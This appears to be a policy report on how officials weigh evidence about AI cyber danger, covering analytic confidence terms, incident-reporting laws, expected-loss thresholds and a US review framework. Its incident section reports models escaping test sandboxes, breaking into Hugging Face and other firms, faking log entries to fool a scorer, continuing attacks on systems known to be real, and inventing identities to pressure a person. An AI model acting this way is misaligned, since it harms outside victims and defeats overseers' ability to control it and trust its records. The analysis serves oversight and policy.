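5. Rehearse the response to an attack, on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

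The agencies acknowledged that none of these steps was new. Most would also help against human attackers, so an organisation can reasonably take them even if the evidence about AI is weak. But they cost money. A hospital may also have to take equipment out of service to update it, and replacing an old system can take years. A manager with a fixed budget needs to know whether "months" means three months or twenty.

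The statement also urged defenders to use AI. On the day it came out, the US order still kept Fable 5 from everyone, and Straight Arrow reported that UK AISI had lost its access to Mythos. Two of the statement's signatories worked for the US government.

Later events, such as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits, support the agencies' sense of urgency. But anyone who knew the usual lag between closed and open models could have made a similar forecast, so the events do not show that the agencies had special knowledge.

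The statement names no models. That suits advice meant for every organisation, since the five steps are the same whichever model an attacker uses, but it also means officials cannot use the statement as grounds for restricting any one model.

### Likelihood and confidence

US intelligence analysts have to be more precise than this in their own assessments. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015, requires them to explain both how likely an event is and how much confidence they have in the basis for that judgement.

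The directive assigns a range of probabilities to each term for likelihood:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

These meanings vary between countries. British analysts use a similar scale on which "likely" means 55–75%, so a multinational document needs to specify whose scale it uses.

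Confidence describes how well supported a judgement is. Analysts usually call it high, moderate or low, depending on how good their sources are, whether the sources agree, and how much their reasoning relies on assumptions. A high-confidence judgement can still be wrong.

Confidence in an estimate depends on the evidence for it and is separate from how likely the event is. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can have high confidence that the chance of heads is roughly even, though heads is not very likely. In January 2025 the CIA judged that a research-related origin of the COVID-19 pandemic was more likely than a natural one, but had low confidence in that judgement. A reader who saw only "more likely" would have thought the case stronger than the CIA did, and one who saw only "low confidence" might have thought that the CIA considered a research-related origin improbable.

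The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse the two. For example, an analyst may not write "We have high confidence that an attack is very likely." The analyst would instead write that an attack is very likely, then explain in another sentence how good the evidence is.

Officials in a hurry need to know both how likely the danger is and how confident analysts are in that estimate. The confidence level roughly indicates how much the estimate might change if officials wait for more information. Suppose analysts judge it likely that a hostile group has access to a model, but with low confidence because they have only one source. Another day of checking might change the estimate a great deal. If they make the same judgement with high confidence, after several independent sources have agreed, officials will probably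 learn little by waiting another day.

A report in June said officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It would have helped to know how probable they thought this was and how good their evidence was, since "suspected" conveys neither.

### How caveats disappear

An estimate can lose both kinds of information on its way to the public, even if nobody involved intends to mislead. In this invented example, an analyst is writing about hospitals:

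1. **The analyst's report:** "Criminals are likely to be able to use an open-weight model to enter poorly defended hospital networks within a year. Our confidence is low, because the judgement relies on simulated networks and one human source."
2. **The minister's one-page briefing:** "Criminals are likely to be able to use AI to enter hospital networks within a year."
3. **The minister in parliament:** "I have been told that criminals will be able to use AI to break into our hospitals within a year."
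4. **A headline:** "AI can hack hospitals, spies confirm."

The briefing omits the confidence level and the fact that the warning covers only poorly defended networks, perhaps to save space. The minister then changes "likely" to "will", and the headline reports the forecast as something that has already happened. A hospital manager who reads the headline can't tell whether the warning applies to a well-defended network and may spend money on the wrong problem.

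Warner's remark changed in much the same way. *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*, published by Security Affairs, presents the break-in as fact. Its headline also attributes the systems to the NSA, though Warner said "our classified systems", which could mean the whole government's. The article also wrongly places his remark at an Intelligence Committee hearing, which makes it sound more like formal evidence. The Economist quoted Warner correctly, but Joshi still thought readers needed caveats, so accurate quotation is not enough when the speaker has left out the conditions of a test.

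Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news, told Straight Arrow that corrections often fail to reach the people who believed the original claim. Officials' best protection is to read the analyst's own sentences, with the date and the reasons for the confidence level, before they act. This takes minutes if the analyst works for the same government.

### The value of secret evidence and the difficulty of checking it

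Classified tests can provide information that public ones can't. They can let a red team work on a real network instead of a simulated one like UK AISI's, where it encounters the actual software, the mistakes staff made setting it up, and perhaps people watching for intruders. Classified tasks are also unlikely to appear in a model's training data.

Intelligence agencies may also intercept a foreign group's plans to use a model, which no laboratory could discover by testing the model. The officials who spoke to The New York Times said that the NSA was evaluating how well Mythos could identify weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Such work shows the agency directly how useful the model is for espionage, and therefore what a foreign service could do with a similar one.

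Few people can check the results of a classified test. Anthropic could repeat the tasks in Amazon's report within a day, but nobody outside the government can repeat the NSA's test of Mythos. If the testers gave the model too much help or counted false alarms as flaws, the mistake might go uncorrected for a long time. The developer also can't fix the problem unless officials find a way to share enough of the classified information.

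The NSA also has its own interest in the models that its director judges, because it wants to use them. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that "we want access to all the models", as Defense One reported. A national security directive issued in June tells intelligence and defence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay. The NSA might therefore play down a danger to stay on good terms with a developer, or stress one to keep others from getting a useful tool. Nothing public shows that it has done either, but an outsider would have no way of noticing.

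A second agency with clearance could check the NSA's results without making them public. In May the administration was divided over who should evaluate models, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Defense One. The White House had proposed an evaluation centre within the intelligence community, and Commerce officials resisted. Himes thought Commerce should have a role too. The executive order of 2 June requires the NSA director to consult other offices before designating a model, but consultation is a weaker check than having CAISI's staff repeat the test. Congress's intelligence committees can also question the agency, but Warner's account shows that a legislator who learns of a result in conversation may misunderstand it.

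Classified testing before release also has a large gap, because the White House told developers in August that its voluntary programme would not include open-weight models. The NSA can download such a model once it is public, but by then attackers can too.

Agencies could reveal more without helping an enemy. For example, the NSA could have said in June what access an authorised team started with, such as an ordinary user's account, and what share of the targeted systems it took control of, without naming them. It could also have said whether human testers did as well in the same time. Officials and developers would have learned far more from those facts than from "almost all" and "in hours".

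## Real attacks and accidents

Neither public nor secret tests can show whether a model would harm an organisation that never agreed to take part. Since September 2025, AI companies and one government institute have found several cases in which a model broke into such organisations or tried to. In the earliest case, spies deliberately used a commercial model to attack them. In the others, a company or institute was testing a model's hacking ability when the model attacked outsiders.

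### A spying campaign that used Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets a model write and run software, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

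Human operators chose the targets. Claude then mapped each network, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it found by intelligence value. The operators approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords on other machines, and the final choice of what data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

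Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Over the following ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published a report in November, but outsiders could check very little of it. The report names no victims and lists no technical traces, such as network addresses, that another investigator could look for. Governments and victims may have seen better evidence in private.

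The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 of Anthropic's labels for hostile groups under the company's September 2026 misuse report. The number of labels doesn't show how many of these groups broke into anything.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of their ability to build exploits. OpenAI had intended the test to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet, and had turned off the classifiers that protect its products.

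According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company had trained to be persistent and never planned to sell. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part. Nobody had told the models to attack another company, but they found a way onto the internet and guessed that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them with the test. They ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

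OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier:

- **May:** Agents, meaning copies of a model working on their own, began leaving each other messages on an internal OpenAI service. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw some of this and some forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue.
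- **5 July:** Another alert followed when the internal service crashed. Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it, shut it down and made some repairs. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. It knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model powered it, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.
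- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data.
- **19–20 July:** A further alert led OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.
- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

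This case is much better documented than the spying campaign, because the victim, Hugging Face, had its own records. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attackers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*. OpenAI also let three outside researchers investigate, from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

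The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and could not search its systems themselves or question the research model. Their agreement with OpenAI ruled out assessing how well its safeguards and response had worked. Some of the evidence was unreliable because agents had faked entries in about 7% of the records, though the researchers found only small, obvious trials of the technique. There was so much material that they had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, and they could not rule out that the model, which had taken part in the attack, had misled them.

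### Break-ins during other companies' tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. Irregular, a security company, supplied the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

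The three cases involved different models:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it carried on.
- **Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on a public site. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model used to get further into its infrastructure. The model had considered that this might be the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
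- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic says the models used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords. The earliest of the three incidents was in April, and the company found them all on 24 July, the day after it began looking. Neither of the two victims the company was able to contact had noticed.

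UK AISI, a government tester, had a similar accident the same month. In 10 of the 122 runs in its test with open internet access, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. They found no real-world harm.

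Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Meta has also disclosed a case in which its systems got into another organisation without permission. It cites Reuters reporting on an earlier OpenAI incident in which agents hijacked a German website in May.

### What incidents prove that tests do not

UK AISI builds a route through its ranges for models to find, but nobody had built one through Hugging Face for OpenAI's models. A range result can only suggest that frontier models can carry out a long attack on a working company. The success of OpenAI's models shows that they can, at least when many agents cooperate and no safeguards get in the way.

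Incidents also show how defenders behave. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, while two of the companies whose systems Claude entered did not notice. A human reviewer stopped the most serious attempt in the British case. Officials deciding how urgently to warn the public need to know how often ordinary organisations notice an attack, which can't be measured on a simulated network without staff.

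These cases don't provide enough information to calculate a success rate. Anthropic found a break-in in about one of every 23,500 runs it reviewed, while UK AISI found unauthorised actions in about one run in twelve. But UK AISI gave every run internet access and counted attempts as well as successes, and some of its tasks wrongly led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the permitted scope. The difference therefore doesn't mean that one set of models was 2,000 times more dangerous. For the spying campaign, Anthropic published the approximate number of targets but no exact number of successes.

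The test incidents are also weak evidence about the products customers can buy, because the testers had switched off some or all of the usual safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both say their normal safeguards would have caught the behaviour. That is plausible, but the spying campaign involved a commercial product with its safeguards on, and Anthropic detected the campaign only after the group had broken into several organisations.

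### Where incidents mislead

Officials learn of incidents late. Nine days passed between the first break-in at Hugging Face and the discovery that OpenAI's models were responsible. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest case. By the time officials learn of an incident, a developer may have released a stronger model, so the incident often shows only the minimum that older models could do.

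The first account may also be wrong about something important. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called one of the models a "pre-release model", which sounded like a product about to go on sale. A week later it explained that this was a research prototype and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part. An official who acted on the first version might have tried to block the wrong model. OpenAI also said at first that the models were looking for the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

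It is hard to establish how much a model contributed. Anthropic based its figure of 80–90% on its own analysis of how many requests the group sent and how fast. Two examples in its report allow a rough check. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. People therefore accounted for between about 1% and 14% of the working time in these examples. But this leaves out the people who built the system and picked the targets, and it understates the importance of brief human decisions, such as whether to attack.

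Even knowing Claude's exact share of the work would not show how much more capable it made the group. The group relied mostly on free hacking tools, and a state can hire people to run them. Claude may mainly have let a small team attack more organisations at once. That is a real advantage, but it is different from being able to break into organisations the group couldn't have entered before.

In the Hugging Face incident, it was difficult to separate the roles of two models. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents to the research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's report describes a GPT-5.6 agent repeating a successful attack that another agent had already worked out. Nobody knows whether GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, would have got in without that help, though an official would want to know this before restricting it.

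The developer often holds the only complete record of what its model did. Anthropic could see what the spies asked Claude but not what they did with other companies' models. A victim sees the attack but may not be able to tell whose model is behind it. OpenAI and Hugging Face solved the case within a day of comparing evidence, and officials can speed up other investigations by asking the victim and the likely developers to compare theirs. This won't work if the attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, because no developer will have logs.

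### Laws that require developers to report incidents

California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers sets specific deadlines for the reports.

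| Rules | Usual deadline | Shorter deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, the police or another suitable authority |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | 24 hours, for the same kind of risk | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority |
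| EU code of practice | 15 days for most serious harm, 10 for a death | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The text of the Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

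1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a high number of casualties or amount of damage, results in actual harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

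Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He was right about the first three kinds, since nobody died or was injured and no one has reported catastrophic damage.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason, that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure exploits. The agents' faked records might therefore count as that kind of incident, although Wijk and colleagues found that the agents faked them to fool an automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff. The state would also have to show that the deception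 increased catastrophic risk. Snow's conclusion is defensible, but he spoke 16 days before the researchers published their findings on the faked records.

The 24-hour rule also has a gap, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require that harm has already happened. Suppose a developer learns that criminals are using its model to enter hospital networks, but no patient has been hurt yet. Lives may be in imminent danger, but on a literal reading SB 53 doesn't require a report within 24 hours.

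New York will require faster reports, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. But *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) shows that the act uses the same deception clause as California. The rest of its definition is also close to California's, so the Hugging Face hack would probably have fallen outside it as well. The EU code's five-day category fits the case better because it includes cyberattacks, but it is less clear how the rules treat a research model that the developer never put on the market.

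If all three sets of rules had covered the hack and the reporting periods had begun on 20 July, OpenAI would have had to report it by 23 July in New York, 25 July in the EU and 4 August in California. It went public on 21 July, before any of these deadlines. California's rules would not have required a company to go public, and if it had stayed silent, the victim might never have learned whose model had attacked it.

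A report under these laws may also contain little that an official can check. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires a report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. California requires the same information. Neither state requires logs or a statement of how certain the developer is. Hugging Face could have filed a report itself, since Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* offers a confidential portal open to the public. California may pass what it receives to the federal government but does not have to.

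There is no comprehensive federal AI law to fill these gaps. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face hack as an example of the danger. The act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down a powerful model. But its reporting duty would cover only events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, so it would not have applied to the hack. The draft was dated 13 July, before anyone had announced the hack. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked for a stronger SB 53.

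### Whether an incident has led to an urgent order

As far as the public record shows, no government has yet issued an urgent order against a model because of an incident. The June order followed a report about a jailbreak. After the Hugging Face hack, the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). A week after the disclosure, the president said, "I don't want to restrict" (The Daily Signal, *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*). House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing, and California's attorney general opened an investigation. UK AISI's accident with Mythos 5 happened only four weeks after the Commerce Department had lifted its restriction on the model, and no new restriction was publicly announced.

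The contrast with June is striking because a real break-in is stronger evidence of danger than a jailbreak that finds known flaws. But there were some good reasons for restraint, and an order in late July would have prevented little. Hugging Face had already stopped the attack, OpenAI was shutting down the research model, and customers had never had access to it. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but with safeguards that the tested version lacked.

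An order could have done much more between 5 July, when OpenAI found that its agents had taken over an internal service, and 11 July, when they entered Hugging Face. Officials could have asked the company to keep its cyber tests switched off until it understood what had happened. But only OpenAI had the information at that point, its own senior security staff had not understood what the agents' messages meant, and nobody had yet suffered the kind of harm that would oblige a developer to report under California's law.

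## Where the line for action is drawn

An official who had known on 5 July that OpenAI's agents had taken over an internal service would still have had to decide whether that was enough to act on. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, offers a simple way to calculate how certain the official must be before responding.

### The expected-loss calculation

The calculation uses three quantities:

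- *p* is the probability that the danger is real.
- *L* is the harm that acting now would prevent if the danger is real.
- *C* is the cost of acting, such as the work that users lose and the flaws that defenders leave unpatched.

Officials who act prevent a harm of size L with probability p, so their expected benefit is pL. Acting makes sense when pL exceeds C, the cost of acting, or equivalently when p exceeds C/L. This ratio is the evidence threshold.

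In a hypothetical case, withdrawing a model would cost $500 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage if the danger is real. The threshold for acting is 500 million divided by 10 billion, or 5%. Officials should withdraw the model even if they think there is a 90% chance that the alarm is false, because the remaining 10% is above the threshold. On the scale that US intelligence analysts use, 5% is the border between "almost no chance" and "very unlikely", so a danger rated "very unlikely" can still justify action.

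L is smaller than the total damage attackers might do, so it is easy to overstate. It excludes damage from attacks they could carry out anyway, with another model or with none, and most of the damage that would occur after an equally capable open-weight model appears. At the recent pace, that would be about half a year later.

C is easy to understate. Some of the harm from the June suspension, for instance, fell on defenders and foreign allies, who had no say in the decision. An order may also make developers less willing to tell the government about the next problem, and that harm comes later.

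### How a report changes the probability

Before a report arrives, officials have some estimate of p, called the prior. If one in a hundred alarms of this kind is real, the prior is 1%. How far a report should move that estimate depends on how much more likely officials are to receive it when the danger is real than when it isn't.

Suppose there are 10,000 such alarms, of which 100 are real and 9,900 are false. If a piece of evidence appears in 80% of the real cases and 20% of the false ones, officials would see it in 80 real cases and 1,980 false ones. The danger is therefore real in 80 of the 2,060 cases with that evidence, or 3.9%. That is almost four times the original 1% but still below the 5% threshold, so officials shouldn't withdraw the model yet.

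Evidence that is ten times likelier if the danger is real gives a different answer. It might appear in 80% of the real cases and 8% of the false ones, which makes 80 real cases and 792 false ones. The probability is now 9.2%, and withdrawal is justified. Bayes' rule gives the same results more quickly, because it multiplies the odds by the ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the danger is real ÷ chance of it if not)

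With a 1% prior, the odds start at 1 to 99. To reach 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, officials need evidence that is about 5.2 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not.

A second report helps only if it is independent of the first. If each report is four times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, two independent reports together are sixteen times as likely, and the second raises the probability of danger from 3.9% to 13.9%. If the second caller is only repeating what the first one found, the probability stays at 3.9%. It therefore mattered whether the other companies that called officials in June had tested Fable 5 themselves.

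The ratio also shows why an impressive demonstration can be weak evidence. In June, the administration feared that Amazon's technique gave access to the full abilities of Mythos 5. But much weaker models could find the same flaws, so the technique would have exposed them even without that access. The demonstration was therefore nearly as likely whether or not the fear was correct, and should have raised the administration's estimate of that danger only slightly.

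### When other models offer the same help

Now suppose that several other models on sale would give attackers nearly the same help. Most of the damage would happen whatever officials did, so L falls from $10 billion to $300 million. With the cost still at $500 million, C/L is about 167%. Because a probability can't exceed 100%, even certainty would not justify withdrawing the model.

In June, Anthropic and the administration were partly arguing about different quantities. Anthropic used its replication with weaker models to argue that L was small. Officials insisted that the bypass was real and suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, and both points were mostly about p. More proof of the bypass could not have answered Anthropic's argument, and a successful replication could not have shown that foreign access was unlikely.

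A low L rules out only expensive responses. If a private warning costs $1 million in staff time and would prevent the same $300 million of damage, its threshold is about 0.3%.

### Reversible measures and a two-day check

Officials usually have more options than withdrawing a model or doing nothing. Suppose they could instead ask the developer to limit the model to customers it has already vetted. This costs $50 million and prevents half of the damage, or $5 billion, so the threshold for doing it is only a 1% chance that the danger is real. They could also spend two days checking the report, during which attackers would do $200 million of the damage if the danger is real. Or they could suspend the model during those two days, which costs $50 million if the alarm is false.

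The table gives the expected net benefit of each option, assuming that the check always gives the right answer and costs almost nothing to run.

| Option | p = 3.9% | p = 9.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model at once | −$112 million | $417 million |
| Limit it to vetted customers | $144 million | $409 million |
| Check for two days, then withdraw it if the danger is real | $361 million | $853 million |
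| Suspend it during the check, then decide | $321 million | $826 million |

When p is 3.9%, immediate withdrawal does more harm than good, but every other option is worthwhile. When p is 9.2%, withdrawal passes its 5% threshold but is still only about half as good as checking first. The threshold for withdrawal is also higher when a cheaper restriction is available. Moving from the restriction to a full withdrawal prevents another $5 billion of damage and costs another $450 million, which is worth it only if p exceeds 9%. An official who compares withdrawal only with doing nothing will withdraw models too often.

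Checking is better than withdrawing at once as long as

p × (harm during the delay) < (1 − p) × C.

The left side is the expected damage while officials wait, and the right side is the expected saving from not withdrawing a model over a false alarm. At 9.2%, checking is the better choice unless at least about half of the $10 billion in damage would happen within the two days. That much damage could happen so quickly if a hostile group were already inside a power grid, but it is much less plausible when the report is that a model finds catalogued flaws.

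Whether to suspend the model during the check depends on the same comparison, with the $50 million cost of a short suspension in place of C. At 9.2%, the suspension is worth it if attackers would otherwise do more than about $495 million of damage in the two days. This reasoning supports a short suspension with a fixed end date when the threat is urgent, but not one that lasts until the parties reach an agreement, because the cost keeps growing after the check is over.

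A real check can be wrong, but it may still settle the decision. Suppose it gives the right answer nine times in ten, whether or not the danger is real. If the probability starts at 9.2%, a positive result raises it to about 48% and a negative result lowers it to about 1.1%, which puts the two results on opposite sides of the 5% threshold. A check would waste two days if neither result could move the probability across the threshold.

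### Where the calculation fails

The largest weakness is that nobody knows p. There is no long record of past alarms about AI models to base a prior on, so the 1% in the example is a guess. If the evidence is ten times more likely when the danger is real than when it isn't, a prior of 0.1% gives a probability of 1%, while a prior of 5% gives 34%. Two honest officials could therefore read the same report and reach opposite decisions. Danger also comes in degrees, and a single p does not distinguish a model that helps beginners a little from one that lets them shut down a hospital.

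Officials can partly avoid this problem by first calculating the threshold from estimates of C and L, then asking whether all reasonable estimates of p fall on the same side of it. If the threshold is 0.1%, they can act without agreeing on whether the danger is 2% or 20% likely. If it is 60% and they have one unconfirmed report, they can wait. The exact value of p matters only when the threshold lies between the estimates, and then it is usually worth checking further.

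Extreme losses cause a different problem. If L is $10 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.005%, and almost any rumour would justify withdrawing a model. Nobody can reliably tell a probability of 0.005% from one ten times smaller. Withdrawing the model could also make the catastrophe more likely, since the model might have found the flaw that attackers later use. It would still be a mistake to ignore such losses. The formula treats a 5% chance of losing $10 billion as equal to a certain loss of $500 million, but a government may reasonably fear the first more if the damage would be permanent or would fall on one city.

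The calculation also offers little protection against political motives. An official who dislikes a developer can choose a high L, and one who wants to please it can choose a high C. Even an official with no such motive has lopsided incentives, because the public will blame the government for an attack it failed to prevent but will rarely hear of a flaw a defender failed to find. Writing down p, L and C, with reasons, before the decision would help, because others could then compare the figures with what happened and with those used for another company's model.

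### What section 3 of the executive order does

The White House's executive order of 2 June contains no such calculation. Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a two-part process.

Paragraph (a) requires a classified benchmarking process to measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities and determine the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's technology adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War. Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials decide how much a developer learns.

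Paragraph (b) requires a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask the government whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early. The framework must protect the developer's secrets and guard against misuse by insiders.

In the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to the trusted partners. Many descriptions get this slightly wrong. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), for example, describes the 30 days as a period before the model's public release. The partners then have the model to themselves for a period that the order doesn't limit, so a developer that takes part fully could keep a model from the public for much longer than 30 days.

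Paragraph (c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. That limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing powers untouched, so the Commerce Department could restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days later without breaking the order.

The designation depends on a model's ability. Paragraph (a) does not mention safeguards, attackers' intentions or an imminent attack. If the model underlying Fable 5 and Mythos 5 passed the threshold, it would have done so both before Amazon found the jailbreak and after Anthropic blocked the technique. The order also provides for defensive uses of covered models, which can be among the tools that CISA helps hospitals and utilities get.

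### The unpublished framework

The White House met the 1 August deadline but did not publish the result. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* quotes an official who said that a document being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, citing Politico, reports that the three companies asked to keep running A/B tests (comparisons of two versions of a model) without government interference, and that the White House agreed.

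On 4 August, officials presented the framework to a larger group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Companies that weren't invited remained uninformed, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and neither the European Union nor Britain would say whether it expected early access as a trusted partner. It is unclear what the meeting settled. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies agreed to the arrangement, but the White House announced no agreement and Forlini thought the text might still be a draft.

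Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports the following:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- Nothing in the framework restricts open models that are already public.
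- During the government's review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several offices carry out the review.
- Companies should submit versions close to the one they plan to release.

The order covers any model that passes the secret cyber threshold, whether or not its weights are public. The framework's reported definition apparently excludes open models, however well they hack, but its "national security risks" could also include dangers unrelated to hacking. Two officials using different definitions could therefore disagree about whether the same model is covered.

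One reported rule limits access to the model by "employees" during the review. Nolan thinks "employees" may mean the developer's staff, in which case the rule would address the danger of companies using unreleased models internally. Such a rule would have been relevant to OpenAI's research model in July. But the order asks for insider-risk protections in connection with the government's access, so the rule may instead concern government employees.

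When officials ask for a nearly finished model, they can test something close to what customers will get, including its safeguards. But if they find a serious problem, the developer has little time to fix it before the planned release, and both sides will be under pressure. Testing an earlier version would give more warning, but that version might behave differently from the final one.

### How officials have used the framework

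Officials were reviewing models before the framework existed. They worked with OpenAI on GPT-5.6 and had early access to Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to Forlini.

A lawsuit provides the best evidence of later use. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, then sued. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the order makes only the benchmarking method secret, and that the framework appears unclassified because officials have shown it to private companies. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal.

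The government did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small AI news site, describes the list. It includes the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, and a draft executive order from May. The other 28 records, dated between 25 June and 17 September, are messages to AI laboratories listing trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

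These messages show that officials were choosing partners until at least mid-September. The earliest were sent five weeks before the framework, so officials had begun choosing partners before the rules were complete. The government says that it drew the partners from confidential customer lists, which suggests that a developer's existing customers have a better chance of being chosen than a hospital or utility that has never dealt with the developer. Bot Mutiny's description does not identify a model, a test result or a case in which officials asked for a delay.

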